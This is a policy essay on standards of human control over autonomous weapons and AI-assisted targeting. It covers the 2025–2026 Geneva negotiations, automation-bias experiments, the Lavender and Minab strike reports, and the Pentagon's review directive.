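**Tracking** requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One test is to change a fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes with it. If a vehicle marked for attack turns out to be an ambulance and the system holds fire, it has tracked a reason that its commanders care about, or ought to. The system can meet this condition with nobody watching, and with any number of devices between the commander and the explosion. Even a pilot with a joystick may fail to meet it if the video is too blurred to show a red cross.

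**Tracing** requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows how often a classifier mistakes lorries for tanks, but thinks only the soldiers are responsible for the results, meets only the first requirement. A commander who accepts responsibility but has no idea of the error rate meets only the second. Even if the two together know everything necessary, the condition fails unless one of them could reasonably have known both things.

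The account explains how people can control a system without operating it remotely, and why a person at a console may have no control. It is less useful as an inspection standard because it does not specify how many reasons a system must track to pass. A drone might, for example, recognise a red cross but not a white flag. The account also needs to specify whose reasons are relevant, because a commander's orders may conflict with the law. In war, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions supply part of the answer.

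### The dispute over "control" and "appropriate"

The United States objects to "control" because a person can have it without using any judgment. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US delegation described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. Article 36 had used almost the same example to argue for *meaningful* control. The delegation also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intention better than manual control does. A homing missile usually lands closer to the chosen target than a shell does, though nobody steers the missile. On this view, insisting on control could make attacks less accurate without making them more thoughtful.

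There is also a legal objection. Israel told the September session that judgment and control are possible means of complying with the law of war and "not themselves a standalone rule". If a treaty made them a rule, an attack that complied with every existing law could become unlawful because of how the commander had organised it.

Supporters of control answer that it includes judgment and adds the power to act on it. Norway told the session that people must be able to apply the outcome of their judgments to the weapon. A commander who realises that civilians have entered the area, but can do nothing about the drones already flying there, has judged correctly but has no control. Supporters also deny that they want a person to steer every missile. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC all accepted that control may be indirect, which would allow homing missiles.

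Human Rights Watch objects that the word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. Under the American directive, the department that wants the weapon also decides which level is appropriate. The United States replies that no fixed level could suit every case. A sailor defending a ship has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb may have days, and a rule strict enough for the planner would prevent the sailor from responding in time. The directive also sets firmer requirements, including realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, review by senior officials.

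That reply justifies flexibility but sets no minimum. Human Rights Watch seems to accept the flexibility. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as alternatives, and says that the standard's content matters more than the term. It also calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of it. The substantive disagreement is over whether the standard includes a list of required measures, and whether a weapon that fails them is banned.

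### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace "control" with "command". They think "control" implies a simple machine micromanaged by a person, a description that will fit military robots less well as they become more autonomous.

Their alternative rests on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns the execution of orders. Many Western armies also practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Meaningful human command would extend this to machines. A commander would tell a group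 of drones what to achieve and within what limits, and would monitor progress without directing each movement.

The proposal describes how officers already think, and it emphasises the orders given before launch, when most of the important decisions about autonomous weapons are made. But mission command depends on trust in the subordinate. A lieutenant who receives a bad order can ask what it means, refuse it if it is unlawful, and face a court-martial for what she does. A drone cannot do any of these things in the way a lieutenant can. Hepworth and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they judge several principles of mission command to be both applicable and not applicable to machines.

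They also attack a version of meaningful human control that few of its defenders hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow a machine much freedom if it responds to the right reasons, and the ICRC asks for control over effects. An army that followed those accounts would have to set clear limits for its drones and check that they stay within them, which is most of what meaningful human command requires. The proposal differs from meaningful human control more in tone than in safeguards. One risk is that "command" would let an army claim the commander's authority over a machine without showing that the machine can follow the commander's intent.

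### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

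The most detailed public draft on the human role is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the group of experts had reached by 18 December of that year. It provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should ensure this by, among other things,

- operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
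- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself;
- preventing a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects.

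None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. The draft also forbids using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

The group's last week of meetings began on 31 August 2026. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the list of measures and to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, instead proposed "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Pakistan replied that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "control" without "human" might imply that a machine could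 control itself.

A second, more important disagreement was over when people must exercise control. The chair's text allowed them to exercise it directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway feared that one decision before launch would then be enough, although Article 57 requires constant care and therefore new judgments when circumstances change. It wanted people to remain able to act on those judgments while the weapon operates. Singapore thought a similar Irish proposal impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people need this ability only when the law requires a judgment. This seems a good answer, because the law requires only feasible precautions, and very little is feasible in the last seconds before a missile hits. Israel wanted to remove even the determination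 before launch, since it might imply that a person must decide on each use of the weapon.

States also disagreed on whether the listed measures were compulsory. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances and said the United States and South Korea read them the same way. The ICRC considered every measure necessary, though the details could vary. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which he had cut from his revision. Norway valued that limit because it can make a weapon stop until someone authorises it again.

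The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said its elements included a requirement for control and human judgment. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair had earlier dropped a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of unlawful autonomous weapons because some states rejected the word "shall", and "should" would have weakened existing duties. Turkey said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard.

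The text's definition moved away from the Pentagon's approach. In den Bosch told the last day's session, according to the United Nations transcript, that the definition covers a system because of what it is *capable* of doing, whatever its designers intended. The American directive gives more weight to design: it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are designed to function as autonomous weapons. But in den Bosch's "specific group" of targets, like the directive's, is one that personnel have themselves identified.

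In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey opposed using the text as a basis for a binding treaty. Britain, France and China accepted or welcomed the consensus report but did not commit to a binding instrument in their statements that month.

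The review conference in November produced a compromise. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but could not win consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November, the parties agreed to a two-year process. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

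Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The mandate improves on the previous one because the experts can now go beyond "elements". But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

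### The building and the swarm

The standards give different results for an autonomous weapon than for the officer on night duty, who has two minutes to approve a strike on a suspected command post. Suppose a commander launches twenty drones into a valley ten kilometres square for one hour, programmed to attack any tank they detect. Scouts saw no civilians there half an hour earlier. Jamming prevents anyone from recalling the drones, but they shut down automatically when the hour ends.

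| Standard | The building | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Unclear, especially if only a queue of targets makes the time short | Probably met, if tests show that the drones keep to their limits |
| Meaningful human control, as Article 36 uses it | Not met | Doubtful, because one decision covers up to twenty attacks |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Met, at least in form | Met through limits set before launch |
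| ICRC position | Its special limits on autonomous weapons do not apply | Allowed against tanks if the commander can limit the effects; banned against people |
| Tracking and tracing | Both doubtful | Tracking doubtful; tracing can be met |
| Meaningful human command | Doubtful, because the officer mostly reacts to the software | Met, if the drones reliably follow the commander's intent |
| December 2025 draft | Does not apply | Applies, and can be satisfied |

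The American directive probably does not cover the building software, so the first verdict on the building applies the directive's standard by analogy. Like the button-presser in the delegation's example, an officer who approves a strike only because the software recommends it exercises hardly any judgment. So little judgment might still be "appropriate" if enemy missiles were about to launch. Even then, the strike would fail Article 36's test, because the officer has an undated image and does not know what the enemy would lose. The strike might nevertheless be lawful, since the law of war requires feasible precautions rather than perfect information.

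The problem in the building example is clearer under the tracking condition. If the enemy moved out yesterday and a family moved in, the score might still be 0.91, and the officer may not have time to discover the change in two minutes. Meeting the tracing condition depends on whether the officer, or the commander who set the time limit, could have learned how often such scores are wrong.

The hardest question about the swarm is what happens after launch. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the valley in ten minutes, so the scouts' report may be out of date before the first attack. Under Israel's proposed wording, measures taken in advance would be enough, provided that the attack complies with the law. The swarm would probably not meet Norway's wording, because nobody could act on the news that civilians had arrived. The December draft is easier to meet on this point, since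 it accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to a recall signal. The crew of a damaged tank might also climb out with their hands up. Unless the drones can recognise surrender, the swarm fails to track one of the most important reasons to stop, even though its target is a tank.

The ICRC's limits reverse the usual ranking of the two cases. They allow the swarm to hunt tanks without a person approving each strike, because tanks are military by nature. They would forbid the headquarters software from striking the building on its own, because a house becomes a military objective only through its use, and because the phone signals that helped identify it may amount to a target profile that represents people. These limits no longer apply once an officer has to press a button, even if the officer knows only what the software supplied.

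## When a person's approval amounts to a judgment

The tracking test from the theory of meaningful human control also applies to one officer's approval of a strike. The approval is a judgment only if different facts would have led the officer to a different answer. For the facts to matter, the officer needs time to examine them, some information that does not come from the software, and an understanding of how the software fails. The officer also needs the authority to refuse and must be able to use it without suffering for it.

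Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use a similar list by Sterz and colleagues. On that list, effective overseers have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of themselves (rested and sober, for instance) and want to do the job properly. Overseers don't control much of this themselves, because the organisation decides how many files they receive in an hour and what happens to those who repeatedly refuse approval. In September 2026, five witnesses discussed the same problem at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress.

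### Checking the five conditions

Time is the easiest condition to check, because software can record when an officer opens a file and when the officer approves it. An inspector should compare the time between the two with the time the work requires. If loading and reading the newest satellite image takes 40 seconds, an officer who approves the file after 20 seconds has not used it. Averages are a poor guide, because a few long reviews can raise the average while most files get a glance. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems at once could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm.

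Information is independent if it would have looked different had the software been wrong. The commission opened its hearing with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, when the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing to celebrate the wedding. A program with only the sound of gunfire and a picture of the weapon would have had no basis for holding fire. Nobody at a headquarters can look the target in the eye, but an inspector can trace each item on the approval screen to its origin, note its date, and count items that come from the same old database entry as one source.

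Officers who understand how a system fails know roughly how often it is wrong and in what circumstances. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can substantially change its outputs. He wants specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. An instructor could test an officer's understanding by handing over twenty old files with known outcomes and asking which of the software's recommendations were wrong. The instructor could also ask what a score of 0.91 means. An officer who thinks it means a 91 per cent chance that the building is a command post may be badly mistaken, because the software may not be right 91 per cent of the time when it gives that score.

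Written rules usually give an officer the authority to refuse a strike. Following a sample of refusals to see what happened next is a better check than reading the rules. If a refused strike went to a second officer who approved it within the hour, the first officer could only delay it.

Penalties for refusing are harder to find because they seldom appear in writing. A commander who praises the shift with the most approved targets discourages refusals without forbidding them. A system that requires a written explanation for a refusal but only one click for an approval has the same effect. An inspector can survey officers anonymously about whether they have approved a file they doubted, and can compare the appraisals of officers who often refuse with those of everyone else.

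A headquarters can't tell from its overall rejection rate alone whether officers are judging the recommendations they approve. If they reject one in a hundred, the software may be excellent, or the officers may not be reading the files. To find out which, someone has to know the right answer for at least some of the files.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers get around this by inventing a task in which they know every answer. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it. Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

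Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

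Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

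The adviser was sometimes right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore measures how persuadable people were, and only indirectly how often the software misled them. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at mistakes more directly in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The two groups refused correct advice at nearly the same rate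 (44.4 and 45.1 per cent).

Those percentages are hard to interpret. The public's 1,592 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds in which that group had an AI adviser, so they seem to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Someone who was right, heard a correct adviser agree and kept the answer would then count as having refused good advice, and the 44 and 45 per cent would greatly exaggerate algorithm aversion. Rounds in which the advice was right also dilute the figures for wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

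The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. People who understand a system's limits ought to behave this way, but it is less clear whether West Point taught the cadets to do so. The cadets had volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with the public's 52 per cent. The comparison of how the groups responded to wrong advice adjusts for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

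Targeting officers may do worse than either group. Participants in these experiments gave an answer before they saw the advice, and did ten rounds rather than hundreds. Their adviser was also wrong often enough to arouse suspicion. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments also could not detect the second form of automation bias, because no participant had to notice a danger that the adviser had missed.

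### Friendly fire, an airliner and Gaza

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones went wrong, and the units routinely defaulted to the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The crew could refuse to fire, but a warning to be more careful would not have given them more time or taught them what a software mistake looked like.

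People had made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. To be a safeguard, officers must therefore reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, not simply reject more recommendations.

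The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they had spent about 20 seconds on some targets before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. That check could not show whether the man had any connection to Hamas.

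The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently whether each target met the legal definitions and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

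These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commander can set the program's confidence threshold, and a reviewer can then spend 20 seconds on each name that passes it. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long the examination took. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would settle the dispute, if the army kept and released them.

### The school in Minab

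The Pentagon has the records that would explain the strike on the primary school in Minab, but in October 2026 it was still withholding its report. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation that month. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, and those who described the inquiry's findings did so anonymously.

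Some facts do not depend on those officials. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted buildings and a football field at the school. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

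According to the anonymous officials, the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system that did not feed that database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, while much of the work took minutes with Maven. Some staff at the regional command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

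Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target or ranked it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. Planners without AI might also have struck the school, since the outdated entry could have misled them too. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases, with no AI involved.

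If the officials are right, AI contributed by leaving less time for someone to look at a newer image, and by giving no warning, which reassured people. That reassurance would be a kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not measure. In this account, the officers misunderstood what the software checked, and more time with the same database entry might not have corrected them.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some. Steve Feldstein had told the Lantos hearing that AI could help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Staff now have better reason than they had in February to trust intelligence that Maven hasn't flagged, but it is also more important that they know what kinds of error the new functions miss.

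A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reported. The finding concerns the attack's legality and doesn't establish what the software did. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than from governments, and the delay over AI's role supports her point. Amanda Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in each incident. Congress already requires the report, so this would add little work, provided that investigators can determine whether AI was involved.

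### A thousand recommendations

To compare quick and careful review, suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Quick reviewers spend 20 seconds on each and catch 20 per cent of the wrong ones, while careful reviewers spend 15 minutes and catch 80 per cent. Quick reviewers also reject 2 per cent of the sound recommendations, and careful reviewers reject 10 per cent because they find more to doubt. These rates are all assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and no army has published real ones.

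| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Total reviewing time | about 5.6 hours | 250 hours |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 80 | 20 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 18 | 90 |
| Sound recommendations approved | 882 | 810 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Careful review prevents 60 wrong strikes. It takes about 244 extra hours, roughly four for each wrong strike prevented, and loses 72 more sound recommendations.

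A catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful rejection. A reviewer who rejected a random fifth of the files would also catch 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but would reject 180 sound ones. The quick reviewers in the table reject fewer sound ones, so they exercise some judgment, though they still approve 80 wrong strikes.

The example also assumes that reviewers get better information in those 15 minutes. If careful reviewers spend the time rereading the same file, their catch rate may barely rise. In a case like Minab, they would need a current image or the analyst's note from 2019.

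### Better review and its costs

Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best counter automation bias make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Adding an explanation to each recommendation is less reliable. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

In one design, the officer studies the images and records a judgment, such as "command post" or "not sure", before seeing the software's score. This prevents the score from influencing the officer's first look, and any disagreement marks the file for further work. But the officer has to do the whole analysis, which gives up much of the time the software was meant to save. The officer's judgment also comes too late to be independent if the software has already picked the building from among thousands, since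 the building's presence in the queue reveals the software's assessment. Headquarters could mix in buildings that the software had *not* flagged, but this would add still more work.

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure whether an officer's approval reflects a judgment. A supervisor inserts some files known to be wrong and some known to be sound, then counts how many of each the officer rejects. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Small samples give only rough estimates. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that occur in practice, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. A false target in a live queue could lead to a real strike if the safeguard that removes it fails. A separate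 training queue avoids that danger, but officers behave differently when they know they are being tested.

A minimum review time, during which the approval button doesn't work, would rule out 20-second approvals. It can't make anyone read the file, and a tired officer may just wait. It also needs an exception for emergencies, which commanders will be tempted to use whenever they are busy. A cap on caseload deals with the reason people hurry. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each file can review 32 in an eight-hour shift without a break. The commander then has to find more officers or accept fewer strikes, and the cap is most likely to be dropped in the opening days of a war.

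Audit logs can show what was on the screen, which sources the officer opened, how long the review took and the reasons the officer gave for approving. They make the other safeguards enforceable and help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop a strike. Chapa warned the hearing that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation arose. A useful log therefore has to preserve the data and software version used at the time, which takes storage, and careful handling if the material is secret. Officers may also start writing reasons that will look good to an investigator.

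A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If either can veto a strike and their errors are fully independent, adding a second reviewer at the careful rates above would reduce wrong strikes from 20 to 4. It would also increase the number of sound recommendations rejected from 90 to 171 and take about 208 more hours of review. If both reviewers rely on the same outdated entry, both will approve the strike on the school. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. The second reviewer should use a different source and preferably report to a different boss.

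None of these measures requires equal attention to every file, and equal attention may be a mistake. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak points and concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these methods, not how many errors each caught, and no lives depended on the grades, but focusing attention in these ways also suits targeting.

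Suppose a headquarters sends 300 of the 1,000 recommendations to careful review because they involve buildings near civilians or old images, and that these 300 contain 70 of the 100 errors. The other 700 get 20 seconds each. Review then takes about 79 hours instead of 250 and catches 62 wrong recommendations instead of 80. These results depend on sorting the recommendations well. A site that the database lists as a military compound could easily be assigned to quick review, so the age of the evidence should count for more than the label.

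### When delay costs lives

Defenders of speed object that delaying a strike can also kill people. If a launcher fires its missiles while an officer waits for a newer image, people may die who would have been saved by a quick approval. Rejecting sound strikes after careful review also leaves victims, though they are harder to count because the attacks those strikes would have prevented are not photographed.

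The objection is right about some targets. In the example, careful review prevents 60 wrong strikes and loses 72 sound ones. If a wrong strike wrongly kills *w* people and a sound strike saves *s*, review saves lives overall when 60*w* is greater than 72*s*, that is, when *w* is more than 1.2 times *s*. This leaves out the harm from delaying the strikes that do go ahead. For missiles minutes from launch, *s* may be large, and a 15-minute review may come too late to save any of those people. For a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, a mistaken rejection does much less harm, because the staff can gather better evidence and propose the building again tomorrow, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken strike.

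Minab belonged to the second group. The building was not going to move, and the United States chose when to begin the campaign. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 31 people one eight-hour shift, a small demand on a military that once had a targeting cell of 2,000. Trained reviewers may be scarcer than that comparison suggests, and the review would have had to follow weeks of work on the files. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time available. Commanders can have good reasons for such an order, since destroying air defences all at once protects their aircrews. That justifies striking radars and missile batteries in the first hours, but not every other building on the list before somebody has looked at a recent picture of it.

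## United States rules for military and intelligence AI

No public U.S. rule on AI specifies how long an officer must spend on a target. The law of war requires only feasible precautions, and Congress has passed few statutes specifically about military AI. Most limits on a particular program therefore come from the executive branch, and how binding they are depends on the kind of document that contains them.

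A presidential memorandum binds the agencies it addresses until a president replaces it. A Pentagon directive binds the department's staff, but the deputy secretary of defense can rewrite it. Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, as deputy secretary in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version from the same post. Strategies and memoranda from the secretary of defense often set goals without requiring anyone to check whether staff meet them.

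### A drone's path through the directive

Suppose a company offers the US Army the tank-hunting drones described earlier, which search a valley for an hour and attack any tank they detect. The directive classes the drones as autonomous because they choose their own targets after launch, so senior officials have to approve them twice.

The company can build prototypes and fly experiments before the first approval. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy in 2023. He told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, according to Breaking Defense. After that phase, the steps under the Department of Defense's 2023 text are roughly as follows.

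1. The programme's managers classify the weapon, using a flow chart. If they decide that it needs no senior review, they should record this before development and again before fielding. A working group of policy, engineering, testing and legal officials can advise them.
2. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review of the weapon.
3. Three officials decide whether formal development may begin: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing.
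4. Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They have to look for unanticipated "emergent" behaviour, which might include all twenty drones diving on the same decoy.
5. Lawyers complete a full review against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.
6. Three officials decide whether the Army may field the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment now sits in place of the one for research and engineering. At this stage they need demonstrations and test results, along with proper training for operators and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data and surroundings.
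7. The Army keeps monitoring the weapon in service. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, the modified weapon needs both approvals again.

At the third step, the reviewers would ask what the tank-hunting drones do when jamming cuts their radio link. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within its limits, the directive requires it to stop or get new instructions from an operator, so an automatic shutdown after an hour would probably be enough. The risk to civilians who drive into the valley after the launch is harder to assess. The reviewers must be satisfied that the drones' design and the plan for using them account for such risks "consistent with commander and operator intent", so the assessment depends heavily on how much harm the commander will tolerate.

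The directive does not set a numerical standard for errors either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. Even to show with 95 per cent confidence that the drones meet a modest standard, attacking the wrong object in fewer than 1 per cent of engagements, testers would need about 300 independent trial engagements without a mistake. A drone with a 1 per cent error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). The result would apply only to terrain, weather and decoys like those in the trials, and it would be weaker evidence if the algorithm later changed.

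Everyone who reviews the drones works for the department that wants them, and the directive limits the working group to federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. This makes it easier to share secrets with the reviewers, but it means no outsider questions what error rate they consider acceptable.

### Exemptions, waivers and an overdue update

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first two are semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

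Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles depends heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks as long as it did not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside. The exemption removes only the senior review. The robot dog would still need a legal review, realistic testing, a design that allows appropriate human judgment, and an operator able to stop the cannon.

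In 2023, the Pentagon also extended the exemption for defending bases and ships to weapons stationed away from what they defend. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may fire even when the network is down and nobody on site is supervising it, but the directive does not explicitly permit this. It requires supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not specify what a weapon must do if the link fails.

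In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver covers the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive also require weapons to be tested and legally reviewed, and the waiver clause does not mention those parts, so a waived weapon should still go through both steps. But no senior official would have confirmed that the tests were good enough. A legislative text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

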